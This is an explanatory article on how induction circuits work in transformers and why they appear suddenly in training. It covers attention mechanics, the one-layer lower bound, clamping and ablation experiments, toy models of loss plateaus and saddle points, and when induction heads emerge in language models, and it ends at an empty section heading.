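# How induction heads form: a sudden transition in transformer training

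## What an induction circuit computes

An induction circuit is a mechanism for continuing repeated patterns in a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. If B followed A earlier in a text and A appears again, the circuit raises the probability the model gives to B. This works for any A and B, including names, computer code and even random symbols. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) first described the mechanism, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic found by analyzing small transformers. It is named after inductive reasoning, because it relies on the pattern that what followed A before will probably follow it again.

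Much of the later research concerns how the circuit forms. It usually appears suddenly during training, after a stretch in which the model hardly improves. The circuit may have several parts that do little separately, so the ability arrives only when the last of them becomes good enough. Alternatively, the network may discard or restructure an earlier way of predicting. Judging between these explanations requires knowing what the parts are and how they depend on each other.

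### Tokens, loss and attention

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At every position, it gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next: about 4.6 for a probability of 1%, 0.7 for 50%, and zero for 100%. Training lowers the average loss by gradient descent. A program calculates how a small change in each of the model's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its behavior) would change the loss, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Gradient descent doesn't move a weight if small changes to it make no difference to the loss, even if the weight might become useful once other weights have changed.

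Inside the model, each position in the text carries a vector: a list of several hundred numbers in a small model, tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, the vector that stands for the token at that position, and each layer reads it and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the update at each layer as a sum:

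new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each position separately. Because each layer only adds to the vector, what it adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. A higher logit means a higher probability. The simplest induction circuits need no MLP, and many experiments use "attention-only" models, which have no MLPs.

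Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. Each attention layer contains several heads, which run in parallel and add their outputs to the stream independently. A head has four weight matrices, Q, K, V and O. From the vector x(i) at each position it computes a query Q x(i), a key K x(i) and a value V x(i). To update position i, it compares that position's query with the key of every position j up to and including i:

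score(i, j) = query(i) · key(j)

The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that are positive and add up to 1:

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / sum of exp(score(i, j′)) over all positions j′ up to i

Finally, the head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by O, and adds the product to the stream at position i. A head "attends" to a position when it gives that position a large weight. Elhage and colleagues stress that a head does two separable jobs: the queries and keys determine which positions it reads from, while the value and output maps determine what information it moves and how that information affects the destination.

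### "Mrs Dursley met Mrs", position by position

Suppose a model is given a start-of-text marker followed by "Mrs Dursley met Mrs", and has to predict what follows the second "Mrs". This example treats each word as one token, though a real tokenizer would probably split a name as rare as Dursley.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it. Its queries and keys depend on position, not on the tokens. The head copies the previous token into a part of the residual stream that the current token's own embedding does not occupy. After this layer, the vector at "Dursley" encodes both the current token, "Dursley", and the previous token, "Mrs". The vector at "met" likewise encodes "met" as the current token and "Dursley" as the previous one.

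The induction head sits in the second layer. At the final "Mrs" it forms its query from the token itself, and it forms the keys from the records that the previous-token head left. This comparison is the match step. With invented scores, the softmax gives:

| Position | Record of the token before | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | none | 1 | 2.7 | 0.018 |
| Mrs | start marker | 0 | 1.0 | 0.006 |
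| Dursley | Mrs | 5 | 148.4 | 0.963 |
| met | Dursley | 0 | 1.0 | 0.006 |
| Mrs (current) | met | 0 | 1.0 | 0.006 |

Over 96% of the attention goes to "Dursley" because of the word before it. If the match score were 1 instead of 5, the weight would be only 0.32. Elhage and colleagues saw that real induction heads attend to the first token when there is no match, and then contribute almost nothing. The start marker's slightly raised score imitates this behavior.

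The last step is output copying, in which the value and output maps raise the logit of the attended token. Suppose full attention would add 4 to the logit. With an attention weight of 0.963, the logit for "Dursley" rises by 0.963 × 4, or about 3.9. If the rest of the model gave "Dursley" a probability of 1%, this increase raises it to roughly 32% and lowers the loss from 4.6 to 1.1.

The rule can also make predictions worse. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tracked a model's predictions of individual tokens in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* during training. Once the circuit had formed, the model got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

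An induction head differs from a first-layer head in its keys. Leaving position aside, the attention score between positions i and j in a first-layer head depends on the tokens at i and j, while in an induction head it depends on the tokens at i and j − 1. Elhage and colleagues describe the key as shifted one token back, and call the arrangement K-composition because the later head computes its keys from an earlier head's output.

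In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) wrote out weights that do all this. They treat a weight matrix as a lookup table that takes one vector of a stored pair and returns the other. This works well when the vectors are nearly at right angles, as random vectors with many dimensions are. Three tables are enough, and everything else in the construction can stay at its random starting values. The first table, in the first attention layer, pairs every position with the position before it. The second, in the second attention layer, pairs each token with the altered form in which the previous-token head writes that token. The third pairs each token's value vector with the direction that raises that token's logit.

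At least some small models do learn to work this way. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, one first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads built their keys from its output. When the researchers gave the model a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, the second-layer heads attended to the right places, even though statistics about which word usually follows which don't help on such text. The weights provided further evidence. A matrix that pairs each token with itself tends to have positive eigenvalues, and in all the induction heads both the matching matrix and the copying matrix had strongly positive ones.

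Transformers can produce the same behavior in at least one other way. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of an earlier head that finds previous copies of the current token and retrieves their position. The later head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. This version changes the later head's query instead of its key, but it still requires two heads in sequence.

### Why one attention layer is not enough

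In a model with a single attention layer, a head at the second "Mrs" can easily attend to the first "Mrs", because the tokens are the same. But the vector there contains nothing about what came next. The head has to attend to "Dursley" instead, and the key there depends only on that token and its position, so it would be the same if the text had begun "Mr Dursley".

One-layer models use a cruder method. Elhage and colleagues describe them as collections of skip-trigrams, rules of the form "if A appeared somewhere earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely". Many of these rules copy earlier tokens. By their eigenvalue measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one such model were mainly copying heads. A one-layer model can therefore make "Dursley" more likely after "Mrs" if the name has appeared before and surnames tended to follow "Mrs" in the training data, but it cannot use the fact that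 "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier in this text. The rules also interfere with each other. A single head that promotes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay", because separate tables determine where it attends and what it outputs.

Bietti and colleagues generated sequences of characters in which the same character always followed a given trigger character within a sequence, but that character varied between sequences. From a trigger's second appearance on, a two-layer model predicted the next character with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% when the triggers varied. A one-layer model was around 55% accurate.

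Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a lower bound on the size of a one-layer transformer that can solve this task. The model must output, at every position, the token that came right after the most recent earlier copy of the current token, or a special symbol if there is no earlier copy. Suppose a one-layer transformer has h heads, m-dimensional vectors and p bits of precision for each number. For it to solve the task on every sequence of length n over an alphabet of three symbols, h × m × p must grow at least in proportion to n.

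The proof treats the transformer as a way of sending messages. Alice holds k secret bits, and Bob holds the index of the one he wants to know. If only Alice can send messages, she must send at least k bits, because she doesn't know which one Bob needs. Their inputs alternate in one sequence, which ends with a question mark. Before each of Alice's bits, Bob puts a question mark if he wants that bit and a zero otherwise. The right answer to the induction task at the last position is then the bit Bob wants. An attention head computes a weighted average, which splits into a sum over Alice's positions and a sum over Bob's. Alice can therefore send Bob the totals for her positions, using a number of bits proportional to m × p for each head. If the transformer always gets the answer right, those totals must amount to at least k bits, and k is about half of n.

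A two-layer transformer can be much smaller. When the alphabet has at most n symbols, it can do the task with a constant number of heads, a constant dimension and a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of n. A single layer of fixed size must fail at some text length, so *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built constructions, uses more than one layer for its induction head.

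The theorem concerns only what a network can represent, though, not what training finds. It applies to networks that answer correctly on every possible sequence, and it bounds the product of heads, dimension and precision. As *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) points out, bounds of this type do not show that some fixed number of heads fails at every dimension and precision. The bound also doesn't rule out models of ordinary size. The one-layer models of Olsson and colleagues had 12 heads and 768 dimensions and read up to 8,192 tokens, and 12 times 768 is already 9,216 before multiplying by the bits of precision. Such a model probably fails simply because its keys contain no information about the preceding token. The theorem allows an arbitrary function after the attention layer, so a large enough network could gather the whole text and do the lookup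 there, but nothing suggests that ordinary one-layer models learn to do that.

### Five computations, three parts

The induction circuit is more complicated than "two heads" makes it sound. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) lists five computations, all of which have to work.

| Computation | In the example | Part |
|---|---|---|
| Attend to the previous token | "Dursley" puts its weight on the first "Mrs" | previous-token head |
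| Copy that token forward | the head writes "preceded by Mrs" at "Dursley" | previous-token head |
| Route queries, keys and values | the induction head takes its query from the current "Mrs", its key from the record at "Dursley", and its value from "Dursley" itself | queries and keys: match step; values: output-copy step |
| Match | the query for "Mrs" gives a high score with the record of "Mrs" | match step |
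| Copy to the output | attention to "Dursley" raises the logit of "Dursley" | output-copy step |

By the second layer, the vector at "Dursley" is a sum that includes the token itself and a record of the token before it. The key map has to read the record and ignore the token. If it reads the token instead, the head attends to earlier copies of "Mrs" rather than the word after them. The value map may have to read the token and ignore the record at the same position.

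Singh and colleagues group the five into the three parts in the last column based on clamping experiments, which hold chosen internal activations at set values throughout training so that the rest of the network learns around them. The grouping also matches how the weights are divided. The match step uses the induction head's query and key maps, and the output-copy step uses its value and output maps, so training has to get two parts of the same head right separately. A perfect match step changes no prediction if the head's output is noise. The record that the previous-token head writes does nothing for this circuit until a later key map reads it.

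Each part of the circuit is a role that several heads can share. Singh and colleagues trained networks to match images with labels, and all eight second-layer heads showed some induction-like behavior. Three first-layer heads acted as previous-token heads, with many-to-many connections between the two groups.

### Scores and ablations

To follow the circuit through training, researchers need measures they can compute at every checkpoint. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one and raises that token's logit. The prefix-matching score measures the attention part of this definition. To compute it, they draw 25 random tokens, repeat the sequence four times after a start marker, and average the head's attention from each token to the tokens that followed its earlier copies. A score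 near 1 means that almost all the head's attention goes to those tokens. Because the tokens are random, heads that merely attend to plausible next words don't score high.

The prefix-matching score measures only attention, so a head can score well on it and still contribute little to the prediction. Olsson and colleagues use a separate copying score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much a head raises the logit of the attended token relative to those of other tokens. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that repeats text literally scored 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying. Another, which helps translate between English, French and German, scored 0.85 on prefix matching and 0.20 on copying. A third measure, the previous-token score, is the average attention from each position to the one just before it in ordinary text.

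The in-context learning score measures how much a whole model uses earlier text to predict later text better, with no change to its weights. It is the average loss at the 500th token minus the average loss at the 50th. A model that benefits from context has a lower loss at the 500th token, so its score is negative, and a larger gap means more in-context learning. (Olsson and colleagues sometimes subtract the other way round.) The choice of 50 and 500 is fairly arbitrary, but they found that other choices led to the same conclusions. A more serious weakness is that the score does not isolate any one ability. Removing heads unrelated to induction often widened the gap. Their explanation is that a model worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from context.

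Ablation means removing a component to see what the model loses. In a full ablation, the experimenter replaces a head's output with zeros and lets everything downstream change. In a pattern-preserving ablation, the experimenter first runs the intact model and saves all its attention weights, then zeroes the head's output and runs the model again using the saved weights. The choice matters for this circuit because a previous-token head contributes by steering the induction head's attention. A pattern-preserving ablation leaves that steering in place, so the previous-token head can look useless even though the circuit depends on it.

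Spare heads can also mislead an experimenter. Singh and colleagues removed second-layer heads one at a time from a fully trained network. Removing even the strongest head lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, because the others could make up for its loss. Yet that same head reached 98% accuracy with all the other second-layer heads switched off.

Ablation can also help measure how much of the circuit's effect its simple description explains. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported such a test in a comment published with the paper of Olsson and colleagues. His group found induction circuits in two-layer attention-only models and replaced the heads' attention with idealized versions. Exact attention to the previous token avoided 99% of the increase in loss caused by ablating the previous-token head. For the induction head, a rule of attending to exact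 matches, and to the first token otherwise, avoided about 65%. Letting the rule also match on the last two tokens added another 10 points, leaving about a quarter of that head's effect unexplained.

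## Two explanations of a sudden onset, and what each predicts

The simplest explanation of the sudden onset, called conjunctive completion, is that an induction circuit works only when its previous-token head, match step and output-copy step all work. These parts improve during training, but the ability stays near zero until the last of them becomes good enough.

On this account, an ability can jump without a jump in any component. Barez and colleagues make the same point about sudden changes in training generally. Someone who examines a network one component at a time may find only gradual change, and that finding may be correct. The account has two forms, which differ on why the components improve.

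### Separately learned parts and mutually dependent parts

If the circuit's parts are learned separately, each improves for a different reason. A head that records the previous token lets later layers predict from the last two tokens instead of one, which helps on almost any text. Copying an attended token to the output also helps without the rest of the circuit, as it does in one-layer models. Both parts could therefore work well long before the circuit does. The match step would probably be learned last, because it has nothing to compare until the previous-token records exist, and the onset would occur when it is learned.

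This explains why the ability comes late, but it doesn't explain as easily why it comes fast. If the last part improves slowly, so does the ability. The softmax makes the onset a little sharper. In the "Mrs Dursley met Mrs" example, if the match score climbed steadily from 0 to 5, the attention on "Dursley" would rise from 0.15 to 0.96, with about three quarters of the rise before the score reached 3. That rise is uneven but still gradual. For the onset to be abrupt, the last part would have to improve abruptly.

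The parts of the induction circuit depend on each other during training as well as in the finished circuit. Gradient descent improves the match step only to the extent that better attention would improve the prediction, which depends on the output-copy step. Learning the output-copy step likewise depends on the match step, and the previous-token head and these two steps depend on each other in the same way. Early in training every part works poorly, so each gets only a weak learning signal. A small improvement in one part strengthens the signal to the others, and their improvement strengthens the signal to the first. This feedback can produce both the long plateau and the fast onset, even if there is no threshold and no part would change abruptly by itself.

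### Reorganization

According to the reorganization explanation, the loss falls suddenly when training removes or restructures an earlier solution that interferes with the induction circuit. A transformer on the plateau already predicts fairly well. It has learned which tokens tend to follow which, and perhaps some crude copying rules. These may use the same heads and the same directions in the residual stream that the circuit will need, so adding the circuit's missing part would not be enough to lower the loss until the earlier solution changed.

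An old solution could obstruct a new one because an attention head can't attend more to one position without attending less to others. A future induction head might spend the plateau attending to earlier copies of the current token. If the first "Mrs" in the "Mrs Dursley" example also had a score of 5, left over from that earlier role, the share of attention on "Dursley" would fall from 0.96 to 0.49. To raise that share, training has to switch the key map from the token itself to the record of the token before it, and the head may do both jobs badly during the switch.

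*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general treatment of deep-learning theory, describes one kind of training transition as a landscape with two valleys, one where the network has memorized its training examples and one where it has a more structured solution. As training changes the effective landscape, the dominant state can switch discontinuously. Taken literally, this picture is too strong for an induction circuit, because gradient descent moves weights in small steps and doesn't jump between distant solutions. In a more plausible version, a continuous path connects the old solution to the new one. The path is flat for most of its length, and the old solution has to weaken before the new one can gain much. This version predicts that something that helped the model before the phase change stops helping, and that the onset depends on this.

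Psychologists use "insight" to mean something more specific than a sudden jump. Shupe (2024), in *The irreconcilability of insight*, lists the features that researchers usually associate with human insight: an impasse, a restructuring of how the person represents the problem, and an "aha" experience. In the nine-dots puzzle, for example, people have to connect a square of nine dots with four straight strokes without lifting the pencil, which requires dropping the assumption that the lines must stay inside the square. *Intuition and Insight* describes Stellan Ohlsson's theory that prior knowledge creates such constraints, and that people reach an impasse before they remove them. *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty* recounts that people's ratings of how close they are to a solution rise gradually in algebra problems, but stay low in insight problems until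 just before the answer. Researchers who study animals often use the word differently. Shupe quotes Norman Maier's 1929 work on rats, which defined insight as spontaneously bringing together two elements of past experience that the animal had not previously associated. Conjunctive completion would fit Maier's definition, but only reorganization resembles restructuring in Ohlsson's sense, because it is the only one in which an earlier solution stands in the way. A sudden fall in the loss is consistent with both explanations, so it isn't enough to show that a jump resembles human insight.

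### How mutual dependence produces a plateau

A model with one number per part shows how strong the feedback can be. Let w1 to wk be the quality of k parts, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect), and let the ability p be their product. The loss is

L = ½ (1 − p)², where p = w1 × w2 × … × wk

The derivative of L with respect to p is −(1 − p), and the derivative of p with respect to one factor wi is the product of all the others. By the chain rule,

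dL/dwi = −(1 − p) × (product of the other factors)

Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, moves each factor in the opposite direction:

dwi/dt = (1 − p) × (product of the other factors)

The term 1 − p, the remaining error, is the same for every part. The other term makes each part learn faster when the other parts are better, and if any of the others is zero, it doesn't learn at all. When k = 1, there are no other parts, so this term is 1.

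Factors that start equal stay equal, and each then grows at the speed (1 − w^k) × w^(k−1). At w = 0.01 this is about 1 for one part, 0.01 for two parts and 0.0001 for three. Integrating 1/speed gives the time each factor takes to get from 0.01 to 0.5:

- k = 1: ln(0.99/0.5) = 0.68
- k = 2: ln(0.5/0.01) + ½ ln(0.9999/0.75) = 3.91 + 0.14 = 4.06
- k = 3: (1/0.01 − 1/0.5) + 0.13 = 98.13

For k = 3, the integrand 1/(w²(1 − w³)) splits into 1/w² and w/(1 − w³). The first gives 98 and the second gives the remaining 0.13. The loss along the way looks like this:

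| Value of each factor | Time, k = 1 | Loss, k = 1 | Time, k = 2 | Loss, k = 2 | Time, k = 3 | Loss, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.490 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.480 | 0.69 | 0.500 | 50.0 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 2.31 | 0.490 | 90.0 | 0.499 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.125 | 4.06 | 0.281 | 98.1 | 0.383 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 0.005 | 5.33 | 0.018 | 99.5 | 0.037 |

With three parts, the loss falls by only 0.001 in the first 90 units of time, then by 0.46 in the next ten. Each factor takes half of the plateau to grow from 0.01 to 0.02. The factors also seem to take off suddenly, going from 0.1 to 0.9 in the same ten units. So if the parts are mutually dependent, someone watching ordinary training would see them all rise together, about as abruptly as the ability.

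If one of the three factors is held at 1 throughout, the loss becomes ½ (1 − w1 × w2)², as in the two-part case, and the time drops from 98 to 4.1. Holding two factors at 1 reduces it to 0.7. If one factor only starts higher, at 0.1 instead of 0.01, and all three then learn, the other two still reach 0.5 much sooner, after about 28 units.

The delay also depends on the factors' starting size. Starting them at 0.005 instead of 0.01 makes almost no difference with one part, but adds about 0.7 units with two parts and 100 with three. The figure of 98 therefore depends on the chosen starting size and can't be used to estimate how many steps a real transformer needs.

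In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the same equations for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one weight matrix after another with nothing nonlinear in between. With two matrices, the strength of each learned association follows an S-shaped logistic curve, and the time to learn it is inversely proportional to its strength in the data. Their simulation of a nonlinear network gave similar curves, though they expected the resemblance to depend on the task.

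Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, derived the same three regimes for deep networks with smooth nonlinearities. If r layers start with weights of small size ε, the time to leave the first plateau doesn't depend on ε for r = 1, grows with log(1/ε) for r = 2, and grows with 1/ε^(r−2) for r of 3 or more. Layers that start at normal size change this time only by a constant factor. The length of the plateau therefore depends on how many parts start near zero, which may be fewer than the number of parts in a diagram of the circuit.

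Those networks have no attention layers. For transformers that start from small weights of size α, *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023) derives a plateau whose length grows with log(1/α), followed by a fall in loss that takes a fixed time, as in the two-part case. Three factors are a reasonable choice for induction circuits because *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that three quantities are enough to form an induction head in a simplified transformer.

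### Multiplying independent curves is not enough

Separately learned parts don't produce a similar plateau, even though they also multiply. Suppose each part follows the one-part curve, w = 1 − 0.99e^(−t), regardless of the other parts, and the ability is again their product.

| Parts | Time until ability reaches 10% | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.10 | 2.2 |
| Two, learned separately | 0.37 | 2.6 |
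| Three, learned separately | 0.61 | 2.7 |
| Two, mutually dependent | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Three, mutually dependent | 98 | 2.0 |

The rise takes between 2 and 3 units in every row, but the wait before it differs. On a plot of the whole training run, a rise that takes 2 units after a wait of 98 looks sudden, while one that takes 2.7 after a wait of 0.6 looks like an ordinary learning curve. Multiplying separate curves makes the rise slightly slower, because the ability can't reach 90% until every part is above that level.

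Separately learned parts could still produce a sudden onset if the last one were learned suddenly. The explanation would then have to show why that part was learned suddenly, and the other two would matter only because they had already been learned.

### From single numbers to matrices

The parts of a real circuit are matrices, which can be right in some directions and wrong in others. Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris studied this case in *Multi-component learning and S-curves* (2022). Their baseline was a task with a single component, such as learning one vector by gradient descent on the squared error. The error in that task shrinks exponentially from the start, with no plateau.

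Their simplest task with several components is to learn a rank-1 matrix, one whose entries are the products of two vectors: A(i, j) = a(i) × b(j). The model has two vectors of its own, x and y, and training reduces the squared difference between their products and the target. Under gradient flow, x changes as

dx/dt = (b · y) a − |y|² x

The first term moves x toward its target a, at a speed proportional to b · y, which measures how much of the target b is already present in y. The second term shrinks x. The equation for y has the same form. In a high-dimensional space, random vectors are nearly at right angles, so b · y starts close to zero and the second term dominates. The loss falls at first as the random starting values fade. It then levels off while the correct components are still tiny, drops quickly once they are large enough to reinforce each other, and flattens out near the solution.

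A matrix of rank r is a sum of r such products, and the plateau can disappear when r is large. With 100-dimensional vectors, a rank-10 target still gave a plateau, but a full-rank target (rank 100) gave none. The loss in the full-rank run fell exponentially and then more slowly, following a power law. Jermyn and Shlegeris explain that 100 random vectors together already cover all the directions the target needs, so each component gets a useful gradient from the start. The components are also learned at different times, which spreads out any single jump. The plateau was more drawn out at rank 10 than at rank 1, however. Jermyn and Shlegeris argue that the plateau for each target vector still shortens as rank rises. Matching and copying in an induction circuit have to work for thousands of different tokens, so neither is obviously a low-rank task. Being factors in a product therefore doesn't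 guarantee that they produce a plateau.

Their last example resembles an attention head, without the softmax, and they called its loss totally artificial. One pair of matrices determines where the head attends and another pair determines what it outputs. The loss is low only if all four matrices are close to their targets. The useful part of each matrix's gradient is multiplied by a factor that measures how well the other pair already matches its target. This factor starts near zero, which causes a plateau, and it can also be negative, which makes the gradient point the wrong way. The matrices have to come close enough to a solution for the signs to agree. There are many solutions, because flipping the signs of two matrices at once leaves the head unchanged, so one is probably nearby. With rank-2 matrices, the loss stayed flat and then dropped suddenly.

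Unlike these examples, language models are trained with a logarithmic loss, called cross-entropy, instead of a squared error, and usually with the Adam optimizer, which scales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. Jermyn and others tried both changes in the discussion that followed. With cross-entropy loss, a rank-2 target gave two plateaus, and a full-rank target again gave none. With Adam, most curves kept their shape, but the full-rank target now gave a plateau in every run Jermyn tried. In a rank-1 test, AdamW, a variant that also shrinks the weights, seemed only to speed up training. These were informal experiments with few runs.

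Adam would remove most of the long wait in the product model without noise, because a factor with a tiny but steady gradient would still take normal-sized steps. Real training estimates gradients from small batches of text, and Adam's progress slows again when the true gradient is small compared with the noise. Mutual dependence can still delay learning in a transformer, but the ratio of 98 to 4.1 has no direct counterpart there.

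The Adam runs also showed something closer to reorganization. When the target had a rank above 1, two learned vectors sometimes grew toward the same target direction. One of them then had to turn away and grow toward another, and the full-rank plateau coincided with many such changes. Jermyn offered this as a guess, and another participant warned against reading much into single runs. If it is right, even a model built to illustrate completion can stall because a component has to switch roles.

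### Three vectors and a saddle point

Singh and colleagues extended the rank-1 case to three vectors, a, b and c, which together have to reproduce a three-way table of products. With a*, b* and c* as the targets, the loss is

L = ½ × sum over i, j, k of (a*(i) b*(j) c*(k) − a(i) b(j) c(k))²

When all three vectors learn together, the loss has a long plateau and then drops suddenly. Holding c at its target shortens the plateau but keeps the sudden drop. Holding both b and c at their targets removes the plateau, and the loss falls exponentially from the start. These three cases correspond to the sequence 98, 4.1, 0.7 in the product model. Singh and colleagues looked for this pattern when they clamped parts of an actual induction circuit.

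The plateau comes from a saddle point, a place where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, like the middle of a mountain pass. The saddle here is at a = b = c = 0, where all three gradients vanish because the gradient for each vector contains the other two as factors. To prove that the point is a saddle, Singh and colleagues took a small step of size ε in all three vectors at once. In the right direction the loss falls by an amount proportional to ε³, and if one vector's sign is reversed it rises by a similar amount. With two vectors the change is proportional to ε². For a step of 0.01, ε³ is a millionth and ε² is a ten-thousandth, so gradient descent has a much shallower slope to follow with three vectors.

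The signs of the starting values can make it harder to escape the saddle. If one of the three factors in the product model starts at −0.01 and the other two at 0.01, the product is negative and all three factors shrink toward zero. Under exact gradient flow, they never leave the saddle. Small differences between the starting magnitudes, or the noise in real training, are usually enough for them to escape.

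Singh and colleagues also used the three vectors to show how observing ordinary training can mislead. They tracked the angle between vector a and its target, and the loss at each checkpoint after replacing b and c with their targets. Both measures changed suddenly, even though learning a is smooth when b and c are correct from the start. In ordinary training, the signal for a has to pass through b and c while they are still poor. A sudden rise in some measure of the match step therefore doesn't show that the step is hard to learn.

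Training can also pass from one saddle to another. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) shows that a deep linear network with very small starting weights moves from the saddle at zero to a second saddle, where it has learned a rank-1 solution. The paper conjectures that a sequence of saddles with increasing rank follows, each producing a plateau. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extend the idea to a general class of networks, including some with attention. Barez and colleagues caution that researchers have not fully established how these dynamics relate to the specialization of attention heads in realistic transformers.

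If the saddle account applies, a network can have a working solution throughout the plateau without reorganizing. At a later saddle, the network has already learned some components, and the next one is still near zero. When that component grows, the earlier ones can stay as they are. Evidence for reorganization would have to show that the earlier solution shrinks or changes, and that the onset depends on that change.

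### When an earlier solution gets in the way

An earlier solution can delay the circuit even if nothing has to reorganize. Suppose it accounts for a fixed fraction e of the target, and two mutually dependent parts have to learn the rest. The loss becomes ½ (1 − e − w1 × w2)², so the two parts have less error to learn from. In Saxe and colleagues' solution, this is equivalent to learning a weaker association. If both factors start at 0.01, their product reaches a quarter of what is left to learn after 4.1 units of time when e is 0, 7.4 when e is 0.5, and 29 when e is 0.9. Removing the earlier solution would therefore speed up the circuit, even though no part had to unlearn anything.

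An earlier solution can also help if it trains an output-copy step that the circuit later uses, because that part then starts well above zero. In the three-part model, raising the starting value of one factor from 0.01 to 0.1 cut the time from 98 to about 28. Removing the earlier solution would remove that head start. The same solution could also slow the circuit by reducing the error that drives the other parts, and the net effect would depend on which influence was larger.

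### Predictions that tell the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about five questions, some of which need experiments that change training itself:

- Are the parts present and useful before the onset? If they are learned separately, all but the last should already be good and should lower the loss in some other way, so removing one during the plateau should hurt the model. If they are mutually dependent and have no other use, they should be weak during the plateau and improve together near its end. Under reorganization, the future circuit's heads may be strong and useful but doing something else, such as attending to different positions.

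- Does supplying one part shorten the plateau? Mutual dependence predicts a large effect from supplying any part that starts near zero, because each one strengthens the signal to all the others. With separately learned parts, only supplying the last one should bring the onset forward. Under reorganization, a supplied part should help little if the earlier solution still occupies the heads that have to use it. It could help a great deal if it makes the earlier solution unnecessary, so a shorter plateau alone does not rule reorganization out.

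- Does each part learn smoothly alone? With the others supplied from the start, a mutually dependent part should lose its plateau and learn smoothly. A separately learned part should follow nearly the same curve whether or not the others are supplied. If a plateau remains when only one part is left to learn, that part may contain smaller parts that depend on each other, or it may have to undo something first.

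- Is an earlier solution displaced? Reorganization requires something that contributes during the plateau to weaken or change its role by the time the circuit takes over. Completion allows the earlier solution to stay, or to fade afterward because the circuit has made it redundant. The order matters here, and it may be hard to see if both changes happen within a few hundred training steps.

- Does removing that solution speed or slow the onset? Reorganization predicts that blocking it from the start should bring the onset forward, because there is less to undo. Completion predicts a delay if the earlier solution was training a part that the circuit needs, and little change if the two have nothing in common. A faster onset could also mean only that more error was left for the circuit to learn from. To support reorganization, the gain would have to be larger than the extra error explains, or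 the experimenter would have to show that the same weights had been serving the old solution.

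## When the circuit appears in language models

Olsson and colleagues made the first systematic record of when induction heads appear by following 34 language models through training, with one run per model. The models ranged from one-layer networks without MLPs to a 40-layer network with 13 billion parameters. In every ordinary model with more than one layer, induction heads and most of the model's in-context learning appeared in the same short stretch of training.

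Before that stretch, the models predicted the 500th token of a text less than 0.15 nats better than the 50th. (A nat is the unit of loss when it is computed with the natural logarithm.) Afterward the gap was about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there. On a geometric average, the probability the models gave the correct 500th token rose from about 1.2 times to about 1.5 times the probability they gave the correct 50th. The paper puts the change at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training text, though its more detailed account of the small models gives 1 to 3 billion. Over three quarters of the final in-context learning formed in this window.

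Olsson and colleagues marked the window by finding where the in-context learning score changed fastest. Within that window, prefix-matching scores rose sharply for some heads, and the models began to use longer stretches of text. Before the window, the loss largely stopped improving after about the 50th token in the text, but during it the loss kept falling well past that token.

The loss curve also has a bump in this window. Loss normally falls more and more slowly as training goes on, but here it briefly began to fall faster, which happened at no other point in training. Because the loss is an average over many thousands of tokens, learning something like arithmetic would barely lower it, so whatever changed must have affected a good deal of ordinary text. The small models with several layers had roughly the same loss as the one-layer model before this point and a lower loss afterward.

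The researchers recorded the loss of every saved snapshot on 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, to see how individual predictions changed. Each snapshot's losses are the coordinates of a point in a 10,000-dimensional space, and training traces a path through these points. Plotted along the two directions in which the points varied most, the path turned sharply during the window, though the one-layer model's path did not turn. The turn occurred because the models had started to improve on different tokens than before.

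In the opening of *Harry Potter*, most of the changes in the model's predictions were at repeated tokens. "The Dursleys" takes four tokens, and the model became much better at predicting the last one, "leys", when the name was repeated. It also became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter". This is stronger evidence of induction heads, because a general improvement in the model's English would not make it expect the wrong surname.

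### What the first record left open

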